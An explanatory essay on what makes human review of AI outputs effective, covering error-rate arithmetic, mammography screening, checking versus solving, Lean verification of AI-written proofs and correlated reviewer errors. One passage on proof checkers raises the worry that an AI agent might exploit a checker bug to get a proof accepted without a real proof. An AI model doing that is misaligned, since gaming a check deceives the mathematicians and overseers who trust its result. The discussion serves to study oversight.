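# Human review of AI outputs: what makes it effective

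## What is a human reviewer of AI output asked to do?

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces before others use it. For example, a doctor checks software's reading of a scan, or a programmer checks code that a language model wrote. Some laws require such a check, and institutions often promise one even where no law requires it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, describes human review as the most commonly proposed safeguard for high-stakes uses of AI. The practice rests on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

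In Germany's breast screening programme, for example, radiographers take four X-ray images of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, the two readers and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 screening sites that added an AI system to this routine between 2021 and 2023. The software scores every examination. It tags the least suspicious, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and it holds an alert in reserve for the most suspicious 1.5%.

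Suppose a scan falls in that top group. The radiologist first reads it without any mark on the image. If she reports it as suspicious, no alert appears. If she passes it as clear, the software shows an alert with the suspect region marked, and she has to decide whether to change her report. If she changes it, the case goes to the consensus conference.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. Doctors in conference recalled 541 of these women, and 204 of them had cancer. Readers also overrode the software by sending 8,032 scans it had tagged normal to conference, and doctors found cancer in 20 of those women. Overall, doctors detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The comparison is observational because radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and the researchers had to correct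 for that choice statistically. Some of the study's authors worked for the software's maker.

### Review and its neighbours

The radiologist looking at the alert is a reviewer, meaning a person who judges one particular AI output and can accept, correct or reject it.

Reviewing an AI tool's output is different from using the tool, though the same person often does both. A user wants the scan read or the vacancy filled, which can conflict with the reviewer's task of checking whether the software got this case wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a personnel manager who must pick the best candidates with the help of an AI ranking and also guard against unfairness in that ranking. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she cannot do both jobs well. The two roles overlap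 most with agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person who sets an agent to work is usually also its only supervisor.

Monitoring a system across many cases is a different task from reviewing individual outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the AI's draft report on one patient. A clinical safety officer looks at false alarms and missed findings across many patients, and a committee can restrict the software to certain patient groups. The officer may find a bias that no single case would reveal, but usually too late to help a patient whose scan the software has already misread.

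People often describe these differences by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", but they use the terms inconsistently. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" reviews overall performance. But in *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, the person "on the loop" supervises aggregate behaviour. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the metaphor in most cases, because "human in the loop" suggests safety without specifying what the human does.

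Approving an agent's action before it happens, such as deleting a file or making a payment, is less like review than it appears because there is no finished product to inspect. The approver has to foresee what the action will do, and a wrong approval may be impossible to reverse. Agents also ask for permission often, and Mitchell and colleagues describe an "approval fatigue" in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.

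A reviewer may be asked to approve an output when it is produced or to examine it after someone has contested it. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists both tasks in a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. She adds that monitoring may cover every output or only a sample.

### Catch rate and false override rate

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does the job. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Take an invented case of 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong:

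| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output is wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| AI output is right | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The catch rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false override rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The 4 wrong outputs the reviewer accepted are cases of over-reliance, and the 9 correct outputs the reviewer overrode are cases of under-reliance.

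This reviewer looks useful but adds errors. Suppose she corrects every error she catches and every false override turns a right answer into a wrong one. Then she misses 4 errors and introduces 9, leaving 13, compared with 10 without her. In general, with *w* wrong outputs, *r* right ones, catch rate *c* and false override rate *f*, *w*(1 − *c*) + *rf* errors remain after review. That is fewer than *w* only if *c*/*f* is greater than *r*/*w*. Here the catch rate would have to be more than nine times the false override rate. If the AI erred only once in 100 outputs, the catch rate would have to be more than 99 times the false override rate, so a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from reducing errors to adding them as the AI improves.

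The sum gives all mistakes equal weight, though they are seldom equally bad. A missed cancer may kill a woman, whereas a needless recall means some anxious days and a second appointment, so a screening programme can reasonably accept many false overrides for each extra cancer caught.

A reviewer's catch rate and false override rate need to be read together, because someone who rejects everything catches every error and someone who accepts everything never makes a false override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrow two terms from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error on given evidence. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious shifts their response bias, which raises both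 rates. Raising the catch rate without adding false overrides requires better sensitivity.

These numbers are usually harder to get in real settings. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw. Each rejection either caught a false alarm or wrongly dismissed a real cancer, and Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to find out which. The 20 cancers among the "normal" scans were certainly catches, but nobody yet knew how many others the software and the readers had both missed, so the catch rate could not be calculated.

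Both rates also cover only the outputs that somebody reviews. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. If a filter sends 30 of the 100 outputs to a person and only 4 of the 10 wrong ones are among them, even a flawless reviewer catches 40% of the errors. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the scans tagged normal, reading work would fall by 56.7% and detection would still be higher than in the control group. But reviewers would lose the chance to find those 20 cancers.

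A Swedish trial tested a milder version of such routing. Scans that the AI scored from 1 to 9 for risk went to one radiologist and those it scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds fell by 12%. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sending fewer outputs to a second reader need not reduce safety, provided the score used to sort them is good.

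### Four conditions for a useful check

A reviewer needs subject knowledge. A radiologist, for example, has to know what an early tumour looks like. A reviewer also needs access to the evidence, which means the sources, data, tests or records that bear on whether the output is correct. The radiologist needs the images, and preferably the earlier ones too, because she can't check a risk score on its own.

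Her judgement also has to be independent, formed from her own knowledge and evidence without first taking over the AI's answer. The German design protects this for the alerts, which stay hidden until she has read the scan. It does not protect it for the "normal" tags, which she can see in her worklist before she opens the images. Eisemann and colleagues concede that these tags may exploit automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output in place of one's own search and judgement. In their data the median reading time was 16 seconds for a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds for one with no tag. (Scans tagged normal may of course also be easier to read.)

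Finally, the reviewer needs time and the authority to act. Recognising an error does no good if her queue is too long for her to investigate it, or if her objection changes nothing.

These conditions cut up the ground a little differently from the best-known account, that of Sterz and colleagues. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk and ask what a person must have in order to reduce it. Their answer has four parts:

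- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help;
- self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

Gaube and colleagues build on this account and divide the work into monitoring and intervening, each with its own preconditions. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

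| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Epistemic access; sometimes causal power | Interpreting the information correctly; skill to intervene |
| Evidence access | Epistemic access | Relevant information is available and noticeable |
| Independent judgement | Epistemic access; self-control where automation bias sets in | Interpreting the information without undue pull from prior beliefs and biases |
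| Time with authority to act | Causal power; time pressure also harms epistemic access | Permission to intervene; an intervention that is feasible in the situation |

Three of the four conditions fall largely under epistemic access, but we separate them because they can fail independently and need different fixes. More training would help a novice who has all the patient's records but doesn't understand them. It wouldn't help an expert who lacks the records, or one who has them but read the AI's answer first and stopped looking.

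Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list because they define it as knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their other conditions already cover. That works as a definition, but an organisation choosing reviewers has to ask about knowledge directly, since it can hire for knowledge and can also lose it. Sterz and colleagues also require fitting intentions, which have no counterpart among the four conditions. Those conditions assume the reviewer wants to find errors, but pay and targets can weaken that motivation.

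Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene where necessary, to mitigate the risks of using it for a specific task. Oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways of achieving this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them, and the catch rate measures how many they identify. Synergy also requires a false override rate low enough that the person and AI together do better than either alone. The reviewer in the table of 100 outputs manages some error detection but falls well short of synergy.

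Both papers are conceptual. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, arguing that it depends on the setting. Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could use their template to plan oversight in four domains, including hiring and air traffic control, but did not measure whether it led anyone to catch more errors.

### Why a reviewer's presence proves little

An organisation can prove that a reviewer was present with a name, a signature or a logged click, but a person can supply any of these while meeting none of the four conditions. The log looks the same whether someone studied an output for ten minutes before accepting it or accepted it without scrutiny. *LAAF* calls the second kind of check ceremonial and contrasts it with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*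 (2026) uses a harsher term, "fictional human oversight", for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently.

Clerks in Poland's job centres had the final say over an algorithm's decisions but lacked most of what they needed to use that power well. From 2014 to 2019, the algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 case in 100. This figure alone doesn't show that they did their job badly, because an override rate counts both correct and mistaken overrides, and a very accurate algorithm would need few corrections. The reasons for the low rate are more informative. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*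 (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), adds that training was poor and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

In Australia, the problem was the goal reviewers were given. Between 2016 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme matched tax records against what welfare claimants had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override the system, but management set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees approved notices without proper review.

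A reviewer who is merely present can make matters worse, because the person who signed off tends to be blamed. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers may become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations. According to Sterz and colleagues' account, such blame would be mistaken as well as unjust, because a person without causal power, epistemic access and self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome.

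*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that better staffing would not make human review an effective safeguard for general-purpose AI. Police forces adopt such tools to save analysts' time, but a reviewer who truly verifies an analysis must redo it, which uses up the time saved. The argument is serious, but it depends on verification taking about as long as the original work, and tasks differ a great deal in that respect.

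## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

For some tasks, checking an answer is far quicker than working it out. In sudoku, the solver completes a partly filled nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving a hard puzzle means trying a digit, following its consequences and going back when two digits clash, perhaps dozens of times. Checking a finished grid takes 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box, plus a check that the printed digits haven't changed. This takes no longer for a hard puzzle than for an easy one, and the checker doesn't need to be good at sudoku.

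Factoring has a similar gap. The simplest way to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 is to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which succeeds at the 23rd prime, 83. Checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. As the primes get longer, the work of searching grows far faster than the work of multiplying, and RSA encryption relies on that difference. But the gap may shrink if people find faster ways to factor large numbers, and nobody has proved that a fast way is impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that the US government and eight technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which does not rely on factoring.

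In computer science, the class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP (for grids of any size) because a computer can quickly check a completed grid. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer. Similarly, when a question has only one right answer, a reviewer can always redo the work and compare, so checking need never take much longer than answering.

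Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, is still open, but on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart about computations that use only addition and multiplication. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the two formulas also differ only in their signs. The proofs show that the permanent has no fast method, although the determinant does. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that this does not settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers may be much more powerful than circuits that only add and multiply. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from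 95% to 96% on the news.

### What makes a task easy to check

Few of the outputs that people review are sudokus. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- speed: a check takes a few seconds;
- scale: one can check many solutions at once;
- low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely;
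- continuous reward: one can rank solutions from better to worse, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Wei wrote the list to explain which tasks developers can train AI to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it. Scale and ranking therefore matter more in training than to a person reviewing one output, for whom objective truth and low noise matter most. If the law is right, AI will improve fastest on tasks with quick and reliable checks, leaving human reviewers with the tasks whose checks are slow or unreliable.

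In some of Wei's examples, checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. In other examples, checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

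The essay takes less time to write than to check only if the writer doesn't check the facts. A writer who had to get every fact right would do the reviewer's work while writing. Language models produce fluent text very quickly, so the reviewer has to do whatever checking the model didn't.

An easy check may also cover only part of what matters. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, though building one takes a team of engineers years. But a layperson who can see that the photos load can't see whether the site leaks passwords.

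Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can quickly mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases makes checking a program similarly quick. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, but can then use them on any number of answers.

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argues that checking an answer is easier than producing it across many fields. His main example is a large program written by a language model. People are poor at finding all the bugs in code, but if someone tells Leike that a certain input makes a certain line do the wrong thing, he can check that line much more easily than he could find the bug himself. This is the idea behind AI critics that report bugs to a human reviewer. He finds the same pattern in sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play, and in shopping, where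 people can choose between phones they could never build. He also concedes exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and he doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's replies

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks people infer too much from P ≠ NP when they argue that checking is easier than solving. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP supports only a much weaker claim, that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

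His counterexample comes from outside NP. A program halts if it eventually stops running. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program *H* could do this. Then someone could write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, looping forever if *H* predicts that *D* halts and halting if *H* predicts that *D* loops. *H* would then be wrong about *D*, so *H* cannot exist.

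A reviewer does not need a general method for deciding whether programs halt, however, because she has only one program in front of her. If it prints a word and ends, she can see that it halts. The halting problem bears on review only if she can be given a particular program that was easier to write than it is to check. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stop when it finds one, and she would have no idea whether it ever stops. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that she can send it back and ask for a program that obviously halts. He compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile measures 6.000001 inches, the customer doesn't need a precision instrument or a philosophical account of tallness, because she can ask for a taller pile.

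This is good advice for anyone who reviews AI output, with two qualifications. First, some of the rejected outputs will have been correct, so the policy raises the false override rate, though that matters little when the AI can produce another attempt for pennies. Second, the reviewer must be free to choose among many acceptable outputs. Countless programs halt, and there are usually several ways to write a piece of software or argue for a conclusion. A radiologist doesn't have this freedom, because each patient's scan has to be read even if it is difficult.

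Wentworth's deeper worry is about outputs that a person or training process has selected because they get past the reviewer. He argues that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that would look good to a given reader are actually good, so a search for proposals that look good will mostly turn up bad ones. Christiano answers that this argument would apply equally to proposals by human authors, and applies no matter how clever the reader is, which suggests that it misses something important. He thinks whether it is easier to fool reviewers or to do good work depends partly on how much time and knowledge the reviewers have. Fooling them is easier when they check only briefly, but he expects good work to become easier when the check is long and well-informed critics point out the holes. Neither offers measurements to support his view.

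Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about everyday cases. Christiano notes that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth thinks this is true only because nobody expects referees or fraud investigators to catch everything. If missing an error meant a death sentence, he says, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a problem is enough to make delegation work. He grants that proving arbitrary software secure is much harder than writing secure software.

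Christiano thinks the gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it varies by field. It is very large in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science too. It is small where everything rests on complicated judgements, and research on AI alignment lies in between. Wentworth agrees that fields differ, but thinks this is because checking is easy where people have found a robust definition of the thing they care about. Without one, in his view, checking isn't easy even in physics. Christiano replies that recognising a good definition is much easier than coming up with one, and that a task can be hard to check and still be harder to do.

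Wentworth's explanation is more useful to an organisation because it suggests what to ask about a task before relying on review. A reviewer can check a payslip against tax tables. But no comparable rule determines whether a child is safe at home, so someone reviewing an AI's risk assessment must make much the same judgement that the AI was supposed to make.

### Confirming an error, finding one and ruling them all out

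Some of this disagreement arises because "checking" covers several jobs of very different difficulty. For example, suppose an AI system condenses 200 pages of hospital records into a two-page summary, and a nurse reports that the dose in the fourth line doesn't match the drug chart on page 112. The doctor reviewing the summary can see whether the nurse is right by comparing two pages. Leike's argument is about confirming a reported error like this one, and it is convincing for that job.

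Without the nurse's report, the doctor has to find the error herself. She must compare every statement in the summary with the records, which is slow, but the number of statements is limited. If the summary leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, however, the omission gives her no false sentence to catch. To notice it, she has to know what a summary should contain and go through the records for anything missing, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

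To certify that nothing is wrong, a reviewer would have to rule out every false statement and every important omission. Computer scientists face a similar difficulty. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but if a very large sudoku has none, there may be no short proof of that. Similarly, one crash proves that a program has a bug, but a program that has worked on a thousand inputs may still have one. Sudoku and multiplication are unusual because a short check of a finished answer rules out every possible mistake.

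Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, says in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) that people generally know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough, but that verification has no such obvious stopping point. The reviewer has to decide what to check and how, without knowing whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

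Feigh compares this with airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that nothing is there. If errors become rarer as AI improves, the reviewer may likewise catch a smaller share of them, just when her catch rate needs to rise relative to her false override rate.

Once a reviewer finds an error, someone also has to correct it and check again. Feigh cites research in which people became less likely to fix a mistake in an AI suggestion the more work the fix required. Checking also offers little reward, since hours of it may only confirm that nothing was wrong. She concludes that an organisation should judge the whole workflow by the effort needed to produce trustworthy work, rather than by how fast the first draft appears. She doesn't claim that verification always takes more effort than AI saves.

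### A proof that nobody had to read

Mathematicians can bring the checking of some proofs to a definite end by writing the theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows by the rules of logic, and accepts or rejects the proof. Aaronson considers this a stronger guarantee than journals normally require.

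On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that the release consisted of a four-page note and Lean source code, without a paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night.

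Lean can establish that such code proves some statement, but people have to judge whether it is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives two lines of Lean code that seem to express this. But the code lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement in the code is false.

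That mistake would be noticed, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by 4, the theorem would be far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Only a person who read the statement would notice that it left out most of Fermat's theorem.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians had done this part in advance. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted carefully. The formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. A reader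 has to ask what each clause is for. For example, the statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns an arbitrary value at 1, and the exclusion keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

The next task was to check that Alpöge's code proved that exact statement, since an altered definition under a familiar name could easily go unnoticed in 17 million lines. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it exactly matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. The proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, so it contained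 no hidden assumptions.

The derivation still had to be checked. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and several checkers accepted it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that one checker isn't enough because any program can have bugs, and people hope that a bug in one checker will not be in the next. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unasked, but he built one of two checkers that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

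On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof of a hypothesis that had been open for 167 years. Software had checked the 17 million lines of the proof, which left people to judge only the statement, a few lines long.

The check did not show why the hypothesis is true. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but that is still a lot to read. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, about another AI-written proof of a conjecture, one she had worked on for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A reviewer can rely on Lean to find out whether a theorem is true, but if she also needs to understand it, she still has most of the work to do.

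Some outputs are easy to check because the reviewer insisted on a checkable form, and a formal proof is a good example. Formal proofs used to take a lot of work to produce. Fortnow's post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a step he had left out of an earlier write-up because it was so obvious, namely that a computer can carry out a few simple operations on bits in a reasonable time. Spelling that step out in Lean is very complicated. He had meant the post to explain why results about complexity classes, such as one OpenAI had recently announced, were so hard to formalise. Before he published it, OpenAI released a Lean proof of that result, and he added a note that readers should perhaps ignore the post.

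So AI has made the derivation easy to check, but people still have to read the statement, and few statements are as short or as well vetted as that of the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic's formal proof of VP ≠ VNP is about 73,000 lines long, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). A reader has to judge whether its definitions of a circuit and its size match what mathematicians mean, and which number systems the theorem covers. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute, as Aaronson notes. According to the paper's title, the result holds "over every field", which includes those systems, so for them the proof must rest on something other than the permanent.

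The statement checked in Lean does not always match the paper's theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed it did.

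Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. Software can still verify the derivation. But comparing it with the printed proof takes judgement, and copies of one model may well misread a definition in the same way, which is the kind of correlated error an independent reviewer is supposed to prevent.

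Sometimes nobody has carefully checked even the statement of a formally proved theorem. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it, presumably because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

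## What makes a reviewer's judgement independent, and how does the AI's answer erode it?

A human reviewer is a better check on an AI than a copy of the same model only if she is right about some of the items the AI gets wrong. People usually call this requirement independence, but the word has two meanings.

A reviewer's judgement is causally independent if the AI's answer played no part in forming it. The condition of independent judgement requires this kind of independence.

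Two judges are statistically independent if a mistake by one on an item doesn't change the odds that the other is wrong about it too. Suppose software misses 10% of tumours and a radiologist misses 20%. If their errors are independent, she misses 20% of the tumours that the software missed, so 2% of all tumours go undetected. But if both have trouble with faint tumours in dense tissue, she might miss 60% of the tumours that the software missed, and 6% of all tumours would go undetected. She misses 20% of tumours overall in either case, so her overall accuracy doesn't show how well she catches the software's mistakes.

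An organisation can secure causal independence by controlling when the reviewer sees the AI's answer, but this does not guarantee statistical independence. In the 1980s, some engineers planned safety-critical software on the assumption that it would.

### Programmers who worked apart made the same mistakes

In the engineers' method, called N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are statistically independent, a given pair of versions will fail together on one input in a million.

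Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Working from the same specification, each student wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had been through several million tests.

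Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on the same case about 126 times in the million, given each program's failure rate. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

The students made similar mistakes, though as far as anyone knows they had not copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. A program that tests whether three points lie on a straight line has to allow for two arrangements of the points, and more than one student forgot the same arrangement. These shared faults probably arose because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When Knight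 and Leveson asked the programmers which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. A common teacher doesn't explain the faults, because they linked programs from both universities.

Differences in difficulty alone can correlate two judges' mistakes. Suppose half of all items are easy and half are hard, and each judge is wrong on 10% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. Within each half, their mistakes are unrelated. Each judge is wrong on 30% of all items, so if their mistakes were independent across all items, they would both be wrong on 9%. Instead, they are both wrong on 1% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% overall. When the first judge makes a mistake, the second makes one too 43% of the time.

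The experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result holds for all software. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

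### How many of an AI's errors could people correct?

A person and an AI system differ more than two programming students do, so their errors might overlap less. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this so far, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Most of the questions resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as judging whether a chatbot's last message deceives the user, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether an agent did something suspicious. The others test reasoning or knowledge of facts and cultures.

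The researchers recruited 416 people through the online platform Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question without help, and other groups of three answered it with one of two kinds of AI assistance. Each group's most common answer counted as the group's answer. The researchers compared these answers with those that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave on their own.

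Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and wrong on 34.7%. Unassisted people were right on 62.5%. If the two sets of errors were statistically independent, people would also be right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and could correct it on about 21.7% of all questions (0.347 × 0.625). But they were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, or 12.7% of all questions. These people had never seen Sonnet's answers, so their judgements were causally independent, but their errors still overlapped with Sonnet's enough to remove about two fifths of the corrections that statistical independence would have allowed.

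The 36.7% only approximates a catch rate, because the unassisted raters were answering questions, not reviewing Sonnet's answers. If a question has more than two possible answers, a rater could also notice that Sonnet is wrong and still give a different wrong answer. The share of errors is also higher than in much everyday use of AI, because the researchers chose datasets on which their screening model scored below 70%.

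Even so, 12.7% is a lot, since someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the people would be right on 78.0% of the questions. A second AI model would be less help than the people. Sonnet's and Gemini's correct answers overlapped more (0.60) than those of people paired with a model (0.41), on a scale where 0 means statistically unrelated and 1 means correct on exactly the same questions. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the people overall, but the people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. An organisation that chooses its second checker by accuracy alone may therefore choose the less useful one.

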